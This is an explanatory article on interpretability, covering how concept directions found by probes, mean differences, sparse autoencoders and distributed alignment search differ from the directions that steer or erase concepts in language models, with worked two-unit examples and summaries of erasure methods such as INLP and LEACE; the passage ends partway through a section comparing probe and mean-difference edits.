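# Do model edits act through the concept directions that probes find?

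## What are concept directions and model edits, and how could they come apart?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The intermediate results at each layer are a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers have found that many human concepts, such as whether a statement is true or whether a review is positive, correspond to directions in the space of a language model's hidden states. Some researchers look for these directions so they can read the state, that is, tell from the numbers whether a concept is present. Others want to edit the model by changing the state, or the weights that produce it, so that the model behaves differently. Reading and editing may require different directions, and an edit may succeed without moving the state along the direction used for reading.

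### Hidden states

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one hidden state per token at every layer. "Hidden state" here usually means the residual stream, a vector that each layer adds to and does not overwrite. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

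new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's state separately. The state at any layer is therefore the input embedding plus everything the layers so far have written. A vector that a researcher adds by hand enters this sum on the same footing as a layer's own output, which makes addition the simplest edit.

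In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that concepts lie along straight directions in transformers, despite the models' nonlinearity, because of the architecture. Some parts of a transformer, including the final step that turns the state into a score for each possible next token, apply only a linear map, and a linear map can pick up a concept only if the concept occupies a fixed direction or subspace across contexts. They also trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage instead of a linear one. When the network learned an unstructured solution, it still got about 95% of validation problems right, while a linear classifier on the same states got about 20%. The argument therefore applies to concepts that a later part of the model picks up linearly, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular direction a researcher finds is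 one of those.

### Four ways to find a direction

The oldest method is the probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from hidden states. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, and converts the result into a prediction. The weight vector w is the probe direction.

The mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, is the average hidden state of examples with the concept minus the average of examples without it, so computing it requires no training. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that this vector ignores how much the states vary within each class. Several well-known editing methods add a multiple of this vector.

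A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without concept labels to approximate each hidden state h as a weighted sum of feature directions: h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error. Here b is a constant vector, each d is a feature direction, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. After training, a researcher looks for a feature whose strength tracks the concept and uses its d as the concept direction.

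Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from an edit instead. The edit is an interchange, also called activation patching: run the network on a base input, and replace part of its hidden state with the value that part takes on a second, source input. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which part to replace. For a single direction v of length 1, the edited state is

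h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

and training adjusts v, with the network's own weights frozen, until the outputs match what a swap of the concept alone ought to produce.

Their toy network shows why the search is useful. It computes "p and q" from two inputs coded 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first hidden unit changes its value from −0.34 to 0.60. The output is then −0.26, so the network still answers "false", although swapping the first input should have made both inputs true. If we undo the rotation before the swap, the answer changes to "true", because the first input's direction runs across both units. On a harder task, which asks whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, the best DAS setting gave the predicted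 output after every interchange, against 60% for the best search over whole groups of neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of DAS in which the rotated state also contains a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

These methods don't necessarily find the same direction. Probes and mean differences are computed from states and labels, and SAE features from states alone. Only DAS uses the network's output to find a direction.

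### Edits and their effects

An activation edit changes a hidden state while the model runs. The most common kind, steering, adds a fixed vector v with strength a, so h becomes h + a·v. Projection removes the state's component along a unit vector w, so h becomes h − (w·h)w. This is the simplest form of concept erasure. The third common kind is interchange, which is called whole-state patching when it swaps the entire state at a location and nothing is learned.

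A weight edit is a lasting change to the model's parameters, ranging from a rank-one update of a single matrix to fine-tuning of the whole model. Weight edits change hidden states too, but by an amount that depends on the input. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, changing W to W + ΔW adds ΔW·x to the result. For a given text, the difference between the hidden states before and after the edit is a vector much like the one a steering edit would have added.

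The causal effect of an edit is the change in the model's output compared with the same run without the edit. In the toy network above, the input (0, 1) gives an output of −1.2. Setting the first hidden unit to 1.34 and leaving the second alone raises the output to 0.48, an effect of +1.68, which flips the answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general account of interchange, erasure, steering and DAS, in which each method changes the rule that computes certain variables and leaves the model's other rules as they were. Neural networks suit this kind of study unusually well because a researcher can run the same input with and without the edit, whereas a doctor cannot see how the same patient would have fared without a drug.

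Studies measure different outputs, such as the probability of a word, the share of answers that are true, or the number of times a model calls a tool. The strength of the edit also matters, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change something. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker compare how steering directions affect the target concept when each edit causes the same average shift in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. This seems a sensible control, though they note that edits that disturb neutral text equally may still disturb the task itself by different amounts.

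Even a careful measurement shows only the effect of the whole vector that was added, swapped or removed. A vector meant to represent "truth" will usually overlap with other things, and we can't tell from the measurement alone which overlap caused the effect.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

A researcher can make three claims about a direction for a concept. The readability claim is that one can tell whether the concept is present from the hidden state's value along the direction. The steerability claim is that moving the state along the direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. The use claim is that, in an ordinary, unedited run, the model depends on the state's value along the direction to produce its output.

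Researchers test readability by measuring a probe's accuracy on examples it has not seen, and some examples make a harder test than others. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots from images and instructions, distinguishes two grades of readability. Weak decodability means the probe works on new data of the same kind as its training data. Strong decodability means the same probe, without retraining, still works when the experimenter changes the input so that the right answer changes. If a red mug was the only target object in training, a probe that always gives the mug's position will pass the weak test but fail the strong one. The paper measures steerability separately, by how closely a push along the probe direction reproduces the true result of the changed input.

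The direction that best detects a concept is not always the best one for editing the model's behavior. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared several directions that separated "Math" from "Code" headings, all scaled to the same length, at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a large open-weight language model. The edits were meant to reduce the model's tool use. The linear probe separated the headings perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 (a measure of separation on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the mean difference scored 0.945. But the mean difference was more effective as an edit. Average tool use on 200 held-out mathematics examples was 0.235 with the mean difference and 1.235 with the probe. It was 1.755 with a probe trained on shuffled labels, so the real probe direction may well have had some effect, but far less than the mean difference.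 This result covers one layer of one model and one pair of headings, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

The claim that the network uses a direction is the hardest to establish. A probe may be able to read a direction that the network doesn't use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes such signals as epiphenomenal, meaning that they are present in the activations but have no causal connection to the outputs. Conversely, in the modular-division experiment the network clearly used the information in its states, since it got most of the answers right, but a linear probe could recover little of it. Steering the outputs by editing along a direction doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction either, because the edit may put the network into a state that it would never have reached by itself.

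### How the warning took hold

In early work on probing, from about 2015, researchers trained probes on word vectors, translation systems and sentence encoders, and found that the probes could recover tense, number or parts of speech. They often took this as a sign that the models used that information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised a more basic doubt, that a probe might score well because it had learned the task itself. They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. A small neural-network probe scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's wider gap between the two scores is a reason to prefer it. The experiment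 bears on readability and doesn't test whether ELMo uses parts of speech. But if high accuracy can come from the probe's own learning, accuracy alone can hardly show what the model relies on.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran a more direct test in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs so that tense could not help. Then they probed the models for tense on other sentences. With the simplest model, which adds up word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, since probe accuracy fell from about 84% to 60% when the simplest model started from random vectors instead.

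Belinkov (2021) reviewed these results in *Probing Classifiers* and observed that the probe and the model are trained separately, and that the probe's score does not involve the model's own task. The review also describes two early attempts to test use by intervening, which reached apparently opposite conclusions. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues shifted a language model's states in the direction a probe favoured, and the model improved at subject-verb agreement. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues removed information that probes had found, and performance did not always drop much even when probe accuracy had been high. The two studies examined different properties and made different edits, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but together they make it hard to defend a general rule that models use whatever probes find.

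That is now the standard view. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes, and Barez and colleagues list "the model uses P" among the conclusions that a probe cannot support.

### A two-unit example

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described a closely related problem in brain research. Their paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal is. A surgeon who used such a map to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives equally large weights to both, although the second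 contains none of the brain signal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same arrangement and calls the second channel's content a suppressor, because it helps the classifier only by cancelling noise.

The same arithmetic works for a hidden state with just two units:

x1 = c + n

x2 = n

Here c is the concept, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and n is noise that is independent of c and has mean 0 and variance 1.

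| c | n | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Subtracting the second unit from the first gives x1 − x2 = (c + n) − n = c, so a linear probe with weights (1, −1) reads the concept perfectly. The first unit alone is less accurate. Its sign is wrong in the last two rows, and if the noise follows a bell curve, its sign will match the concept only about 84% of the time. The second unit alone gives no information about c.

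The noise averages out, so the mean state is (1, 0) when c is +1 and (−1, 0) when c is −1. The mean difference is therefore (2, 0), which lies entirely along x1, at 45 degrees to the probe direction (1, −1). The probe direction is correct for recovering the concept from a single state, and the mean difference is correct for describing how states with and without the concept differ on average.

We haven't yet specified what the next layer computes from the two units, x1 and x2. We need to know that to settle the claims about steerability and use, but not the readability claim, which depends only on the states.

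## How can a hidden state be split into a concept part and a remainder?

To ask whether an edit works through a concept direction or around it, a researcher first has to decide which part of a hidden state belongs to the concept. The usual approach is to write the state as a sum:

h = concept part + remainder

The same methods split the vector that an edit adds. Many pairs of vectors add up to the hidden state h, and different methods give different pairs, even for the same concept in the same model.

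### Orthogonal and oblique projections

With a single concept direction, most methods follow one formula. It needs a vector w that measures how much of the concept is present and a vector u to subtract along. If the average state is zero, then

concept part = (w·h / w·u) u

remainder = h − (w·h / w·u) u

Dividing by w·u makes w·remainder zero, so the remainder adds nothing to the score of a probe with weights w. The projection is oblique unless w and u are parallel, in which case it is the orthogonal projection from the previous section and the two parts are at right angles.

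Researchers often use one vector, such as a probe's weights or a mean difference, as both w and u. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that w and u are different kinds of object. If we describe every state h in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, a difference u between two states becomes Au, but a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw (the transposed inverse of A, times w) to give the same readings. Converting one kind of vector into the other requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, and orthogonal projection depends on it.

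In some parts of a transformer, the coordinates are arbitrary. Attention compares two vectors, a query and a key, through their dot product, so stretching all the queries and shrinking all the keys to match doesn't change the model's output. Angles between directions in query space are therefore not a property of the model. Yao and colleagues note that this argument doesn't rule out meaningful angles in the residual stream, where most work on concept directions is done.

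### Three splits of the two-unit example

In the two-unit example, the state is (c + n, n), where c is the concept and n is noise. The probe direction is (1, −1), and the mean difference lies along (1, 0). These two directions give three natural splits.

| Measure with w | Subtract along u | Concept part | Remainder | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (c/2, −c/2) | (c/2 + n, c/2 + n) | 0.5 |
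| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (c + n, 0) | (0, n) | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (c, 0) | (n, n) | 1 |

Projecting out the probe direction leaves c/2 in both units, so the concept is still present. The original probe now outputs zero for every state, but a new linear probe would get c right about 69% of the time if the noise is Gaussian.

Projecting out the mean difference removes the concept, since the remainder (0, n) does not depend on c. But the concept part is then c + n, which contains as much noise as concept.

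The oblique projection measures c with the probe and subtracts it along the mean difference. The remainder, (n, n), is what the state would have been without c, so the split recovers the two parts from which we built the state.

The example also shows how a split can depend on coordinates. If we double the second unit's values, the state becomes (c + n, 2n), and the probe that recovers c becomes (1, −1/2). Projecting out this probe leaves c/5 in the first unit instead of c/2. The oblique split still subtracts exactly c from the first unit and nothing from the second.

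### Repeating the projection

A researcher who finds that the concept has survived can simply project again. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a method called iterative null-space projection (INLP). The null space of a probe is the set of vectors to which its weights give zero. INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects all the states onto its null space, trains a new classifier on the results, and continues until no classifier does better than guessing the commonest label. The remainder is

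P_m … P₂P₁h, where P_i = I − w_i w_iᵀ / |w_i|²

The successive probe directions are at right angles to one another, and for a concept with two values each round removes one dimension.

In the two-unit example, the second probe would point along (1, 1), the only direction in which the states still vary. Projecting out that direction leaves every state at (0, 0). INLP has now erased the concept, but also the noise, which was independent of the concept.

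Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on gender in GloVe, an older set of word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network was still 85.0% accurate. The method had achieved their aim of stopping linear classifiers, but the remainder still contained much information about gender.

The result also depends on which examples are used to train the probes. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained separate probes on nouns and verbs to distinguish singular from plural in BERT, an early transformer language model. The noun and verb probes pointed in partly opposite directions in the first six layers and were mostly at right angles in later layers. A projection fitted to verbs had little effect on the number information that BERT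 uses from nouns. BERT may therefore have no single number direction, and a probe trained on both nouns and verbs can hide this by scoring well on both.

### The smallest change that removes the concept

INLP stops when it can no longer train a successful classifier. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every value of the concept.

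One half of the proof relies on the convex loss that classifiers are normally trained to minimise. With such a loss, a linear classifier can't do better on average than it would if we replaced each state with the average for its class. If those averages are all equal, the classifier can't use them to tell the classes apart. For the other half, if the averages differ, a classifier can lower its loss a little by putting some weight on the difference.

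It follows that a projection removes a two-valued concept from the view of linear classifiers exactly when it sends the mean difference Δμ to zero. That fixes u, the vector to subtract along, but leaves w open. Projecting out the mean difference is one solution. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the solution that changes the states least:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average state. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales and rotates the states so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions that are correlated with the concept after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

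r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·Δμ] Δμ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. This w is also the direction that a least-squares probe would find. So LEACE measures the concept with a probe and subtracts it along the mean difference, as in the last row of the table. In the two-unit example Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so w = Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = (2, −2), which is the probe direction, and the remainder is (n, n).

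Belrose and colleagues also proved that the same formula gives the smallest average squared change under every inner product, so the answer doesn't depend on how distance is measured. Earlier work had favoured orthogonal projections because they move each point the shortest distance to a given subspace. But erasure only specifies which direction must be removed, so an oblique projection can map the points to a different subspace with a smaller average change.

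A two-valued concept therefore never needs more than one direction. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that gender in word vectors spans dozens to hundreds of directions, but that count probably reflects the repeated use of probe directions more than it reflects gender. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one projection along the mean difference hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on one test of biased word associations.

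Erasure methods can differ greatly in how much they damage the remainder. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP to remove part of speech, a concept with 18 values, from BERT's states. This deleted 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. In a separate test on short biographies, they used LEACE to remove gender. A classifier that predicted the person's profession with 79.3% accuracy on the original states was 77.3% accurate on the remainder, and 78.1% accurate after being retrained on it.

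However, LEACE doesn't always recover the parts that generated a state. It did so in the two-unit example because the noise cancels completely along (1, −1). If every direction contained some noise, some of that noise would end up in the concept part. Correlation between n and c is a more serious problem. Suppose that n averages +0.5 when c is +1 and −0.5 when c is −1. The mean difference then lies along (1.5, 0.5), and LEACE leaves (n − c/2, n − c/2). It has removed the part of n that correlates with the concept, even though n is a separate quantity, because the averages don't separate that part from the concept's own contribution.

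### Changing what counts as orthogonal

Another way to choose the two vectors starts from the model's output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) studies the final step of a language model, where the probability of the next word y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Here λ is the final hidden state and γ(y) is a fixed output vector for y.

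Each concept then has two vectors. The measuring vector, γ_W, is the direction shared by differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king"). Its dot product with the state gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, up to a positive factor. The steering vector, λ_W, is the direction in which to move the state so that this concept changes and others don't. Formally,

λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0

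for every concept Z that is "causally separable" from W, meaning that the two can vary freely. Male/female and English/French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not.

Training doesn't determine the angles between these vectors. If we replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, all the word probabilities stay the same, while the angles generally change. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, under which separable concepts are at right angles by definition. They show that it converts measuring vectors into steering vectors, and they estimate it from the vocabulary:

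⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′, so that λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W

The estimate assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept doesn't help predict its value on a separable concept. More than one estimate satisfies this condition, and the paper uses the simplest.

A projection that is orthogonal under this inner product is oblique in ordinary coordinates. It measures with γ_W and subtracts along λ_W. Because λ_W·γ_Z is zero, the remainder keeps the same reading for every concept Z that is separable from W. LEACE also uses a covariance matrix to get from one vector to the other, but it uses the covariance of the hidden states, so the two methods may not agree.

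The inner product is still in use, for instance in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), but there is a good objection to treating right angles under it as evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and a follow-up, points out that whitening makes nearly all word vectors almost orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. It repeats the follow-up's analysis with nonsense categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") and with random output vectors instead of a trained model's, and gets similar results. Words for joy come out as unrelated to sadness, though one would expect them to be opposed. The critique also notes that the definitions only cover concepts that a pair of single words can express, which leaves out truthfulness and sycophancy.

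The algebra that links the two kinds of vector still holds despite this objection, but we can't infer that the model keeps concepts separate just because their directions are orthogonal after whitening. To support that claim, we'd need to move the state along λ_W and check that the other concepts don't change.

### Splitting with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder gives a split with more than two pieces. If feature j is the one that tracks the concept, then

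h = f_j d_j + (b + all other features + error)

with the concept part outside the brackets and the remainder inside. In a typical design, the strength f_j comes from a separate vector e_j, which the autoencoder applies to the state before setting any value below a threshold to zero. So this too measures with one vector and subtracts along another, except that the concept part vanishes entirely on inputs where the feature is off.

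Training does not ensure that the rest of the state is free of the concept, because different sets of features can rebuild the same state. For example, the two-unit state is c times (1, 0) plus n times (1, 1), but it is also c + n times (1, 0) plus n times (0, 1). A common training penalty is the sum of the absolute strengths. If we allow negative strengths and scale the directions to length 1, this penalty averages about 2.13 for the version that isolates c and 1.96 for the one that mixes it with noise, so minimizing it would favor the wrong version.

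Trained models also show evidence of mixing. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steered one concept at a time through sparse autoencoder features in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and used probes to measure the effect on other concepts. In Pythia, steering changed the intended concept with every autoencoder, but it also changed others significantly. The pattern looked similar when the concepts were more strongly correlated in the training data, so correlated data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

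### Four criteria for a split

There are many possible splits, and *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria for scoring orthogonal ones. The criteria measure information using the language model's own next-word predictions rather than a separate classifier, which might learn the task by itself.

Guerner and colleagues first had to deal with correlation between a concept and the other information in a hidden state. In a language where "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, anyone who knows which verb is coming also knows its number. Even a perfect split, with number in one part and the choice of verb in the other, would leave 0.88 bits of information about number in the remainder, and removing all of it would require deleting the choice of verb too. To break the correlation, they randomly pair the concept part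 from one context with the remainder from another, then measure the information in each part under these pairings.

In the table, C is the concept, X is the next word, H is the whole state, K is the concept part and R is the remainder. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and I_q is the same quantity under the random pairings. A perfect score is 1.

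| Criterion | What it demands | Score | Mean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The remainder has no information about the concept | 1 − I_q(C; R) / I(C; H) | 0.64 |
| Encapsulation | The concept part has all the information about the concept | I_q(C; K) / I(C; H) | 0.50 |
| Containment | The concept part has no other information about the next word | 1 − I_q(X; K given C) / I(X; H given C) | 0.77 |
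| Stability | The remainder keeps all the other information about the next word | I_q(X; R given C) / I(X; H given C) | 0.83 |

The mean results come from splits fitted with LEACE in GPT-2 and Llama 2. The concepts were verb number in English, grammatical gender in French, and opinions about food, noise, service and ambiance in restaurant reviews. Scores were best for verb number, with erasure of 0.78 and 0.76 in the two models and stability of about 1. But encapsulation was only 0.52 and 0.55, so a concept part that looked clean by the other two measures held only about half of the information about number.

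Replacing the concept part was still enough to control verb number. When it was swapped for one from a singular or plural context, the models chose the requested verb form almost as reliably as they had chosen the correct form before the edit. The same edit failed for French gender, where the split had scored poorly (0.57 for erasure and 0.34 for encapsulation). The verb result is encouraging for model editing, but it also means that a successful edit is weak evidence of a clean split.

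We can compare the splits of the two-unit example by applying the criteria loosely to the information about c and n in the states. Projecting out the probe direction fails erasure but passes the other three. Projecting out the mean difference passes erasure and stability, but its concept part, c + n, fails encapsulation and containment. No orthogonal split can pass all four, because erasure requires projecting out the mean difference. The oblique split passes all four. Some of the shortfall in real models could therefore come from requiring orthogonal splits, though Guerner and colleagues suggest two other explanations, which they could not tell apart. Correlations in the data may have distorted LEACE's results, or the models may encode the concepts non-linearly.

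### Concepts that no linear split can isolate

Suppose that two units are each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is whether they agree. The average state is (0, 0) whether or not they agree. By the LEACE theorem, the states therefore contain no linear information about the concept, so LEACE leaves them unchanged, even though the product of the two units gives the concept perfectly.

Choosing a direction by hand doesn't help much, because agreement depends on both units together, and a linear split leaves that information either in neither part alone or in both. If we split the state along (1, 0), each part contains one unit, and agreement can't be predicted from either unit alone. If we split along (1, 1), the concept part is zero exactly when the units disagree and the remainder is zero exactly when they agree, so either part is enough to determine agreement.

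One response is to let the direction vary from state to state. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network as the probe and removes

f(h) ∇f(h) / |∇f(h)|²

where f(h) is the probe's log-odds for the concept and ∇f(h) is the direction in which they rise fastest at that state. For a linear probe this is just the orthogonal projection again. For a non-linear probe it gives every state its own concept part, and there is no longer a single concept direction to compare with an edit.

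Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can protect against all non-linear classifiers without damaging the state, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. They point out that, in the worst case, a state could hold the concept in encrypted form. How much this matters depends on the rest of the network. A later layer that applies only a linear map can't use information that only a non-linear classifier can detect, but attention and MLP layers might.

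### How much can survive a perfect erasure?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) drops the restriction to linear methods and asks how much information any erasing function could keep. Let A be the concept, X the original state and Z = f(X) the state after erasure. Perfect erasure means I(Z; A) = 0, so that no classifier of any kind can recover the concept. The paper proves that in this case

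I(Z; X) ≤ H(X given A)

where the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the state that remains once we know the concept.

The proof takes one line of information theory. In general,

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X given A) − I(Z; A given X)

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is zero because f takes only X as input, so Z adds no information about A once X is known. That leaves I(Z; X given A), which can't exceed H(X given A).

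Suppose there are four equally likely hidden states, where x1 and x2 have one value of the concept and x3 and x4 have the other. The full state holds 2 bits and the concept accounts for 1 of them, so perfect erasure can keep at most 1 bit. A function that merges x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 keeps exactly that much. Any function that keeps 1.5 bits must keep at least half a bit about the concept.

In this example the bound can be reached because the two groups have the same set of probabilities. The paper argues that this is the general condition, so the distributions for different concept values must be rearrangements of one another. If one group's states had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other's 0.9 and 0.1, perfect erasure would still be possible, but it would lose more information than the bound suggests. The results assume a finite number of possible states, more states than concept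 values, and no state shared between two values. The last assumption is strong for language, where the same state may be compatible with either value.

On synthetic data, the paper's method removed the concept completely and reached the bound when the groups matched. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information, but non-linear classifiers could still detect the concept. Two earlier non-linear methods hid the concept but lost much of the other information.

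The bound is probably optimistic for someone who wants to edit a model, because it counts information in any form, whether or not the later layers can use it. In the four-state example, merging x1 with x4 and x2 with x3 would keep as many bits, but the rest of the network learned to process the original states and might respond quite differently to the two versions.

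## Why can the best direction for reading a concept be a poor one for changing it?

A probe has to read the concept from a single noisy state, so anything that cancels noise makes it more accurate, including units that carry no information about the concept. An edit has to move the state to a point where the rest of the network responds as if the concept had changed, and cancelling noise doesn't help with that.

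### How a probe sets its weights

Consider a least-squares probe, which picks the weights w that bring w·h as close as possible to the label on average. The calculation is simplest along the principal directions of the states, which are at right angles to each other and along which the states are uncorrelated. The problem then separates into one small problem for each direction v, with the solution

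weight on v = covariance of v·h with the label / variance of v·h

So a direction gets a large weight if its covariance with the label is large, but also if its variance is very small. The two-unit example, with state (c + n, n), shows how much the variance can matter.

| Principal direction | Variance | Covariance with c | Probe weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.53) | 2.62 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| (0.53, −0.85) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.38 |

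The second direction has the smaller covariance with the concept, but its weight is more than four times as large because its variance is so low. Multiplying each direction by its weight and adding the results gives (1, −1), the same probe direction as before.

Suppose we use this probe direction, (1, −1), as an edit. Adding it to a state where c is −1, which is (n − 1, n), gives (n, n − 1). A concept value of +1 and a noise value of n − 1 would produce the same state, so the edit has changed the noise as well as the concept. Adding the mean difference (2, 0) instead gives (n + 1, n), which changes the concept but not the noise.

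Both edits raise the probe's output from −1 to +1, and the one along the probe direction is shorter. But half of that edit's increase comes from lowering the second unit, which is unrelated to the concept. If the later layers used only the first unit, the edit along the probe direction would have half the effect of the other. We can't determine whether they do from the statistics of the states, which don't measure downstream sensitivity (how strongly the output responds to a small step in each direction).

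### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the probe's weight vector a filter and contrast it with a pattern. The pattern a is part of a model of how the data arise, h = a·s + noise, where s is the signal of interest. Each entry of a gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in one unit. The filter w estimates the signal from the data, ŝ = w·h. It has to both amplify the signal and suppress the noise, and we can't tell from a single weight which of the two that weight is for.

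In one of their examples, two classes have average states of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between them. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), giving the second channel twice the weight of the first even though it has no information about the class.

A filter can be converted into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the states, Σ:

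a = Σw / variance of ŝ

The i-th entry of Σw is the covariance between unit i and the probe's output, so the pattern shows which units rise and fall with that output. In the two-unit example, the probe's output is c. Its covariance with the first unit, c + n, is 1, and its covariance with the second unit, n, is 0, so the pattern is (1, 0), the direction of the mean difference.

The same thing happens in general. Let S be the within-class covariance, which measures how much the states vary among examples with the same concept value, and let p be the share of examples with the concept. The total covariance adds the spread between the two class averages:

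Σ = S + p(1 − p) Δμ Δμᵀ

The classical linear discriminant, w = S⁻¹Δμ, is the direction that best separates the classes relative to the variation within them. Multiplying it by Σ gives

Σw = Δμ + p(1 − p) Δμ (Δμᵀ S⁻¹ Δμ) = [1 + p(1 − p) Δμᵀ S⁻¹ Δμ] Δμ

The quantity in square brackets is a positive number, so Σw points along the mean difference. The discriminant and the mean difference are therefore the filter and the pattern of the same signal. They point the same way only in special cases, such as when the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

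The conversion gives an accurate pattern only if the probe is accurate. In the two-unit example, a probe with weights (2, −1) outputs 2c + n, and its pattern comes out as (3, 1), which wrongly includes the second unit because some noise remains in the output. This mattered little in Haufe and colleagues' simulations because they had enough data. In their 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, the correlation with the true pattern was 0.44 for the weights of an unregularised logistic classifier, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for the patterns they computed from their classifiers.

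Filters and patterns also differ greatly in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once. They then trained probes to predict which states would lead to the right answer. Across 150 probes (25 tasks at three layers in each of two models), the pattern and the mean difference were almost the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the probe's weights (the filter) and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of more than 70 degrees. The weights also changed more than the pattern did when the probes were retrained on different questions.

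For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas built their edits from class averages instead of probe weights. For each question, they took the average of the successful states, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and rotated the model's state to point along the result. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. These results don't include a comparison with probe directions, and finding the successful states required the correct answers. Averaging also doesn't guarantee a good edit, since a single direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave 46% and 50%, no better than the unedited models.

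### From the probe to the mean difference in small steps

Some earlier studies compared the two kinds of direction as edits. Sadeghi and Becker cite Li and colleagues (2023) and Marks and Tegmark (2024) as finding that the mean difference can steer better than a trained probe. They also cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, where the two directions could detect a concept equally well and still differ as edits. Because these studies compared two fixed directions, they could not show whether a direction between them would work better than either.

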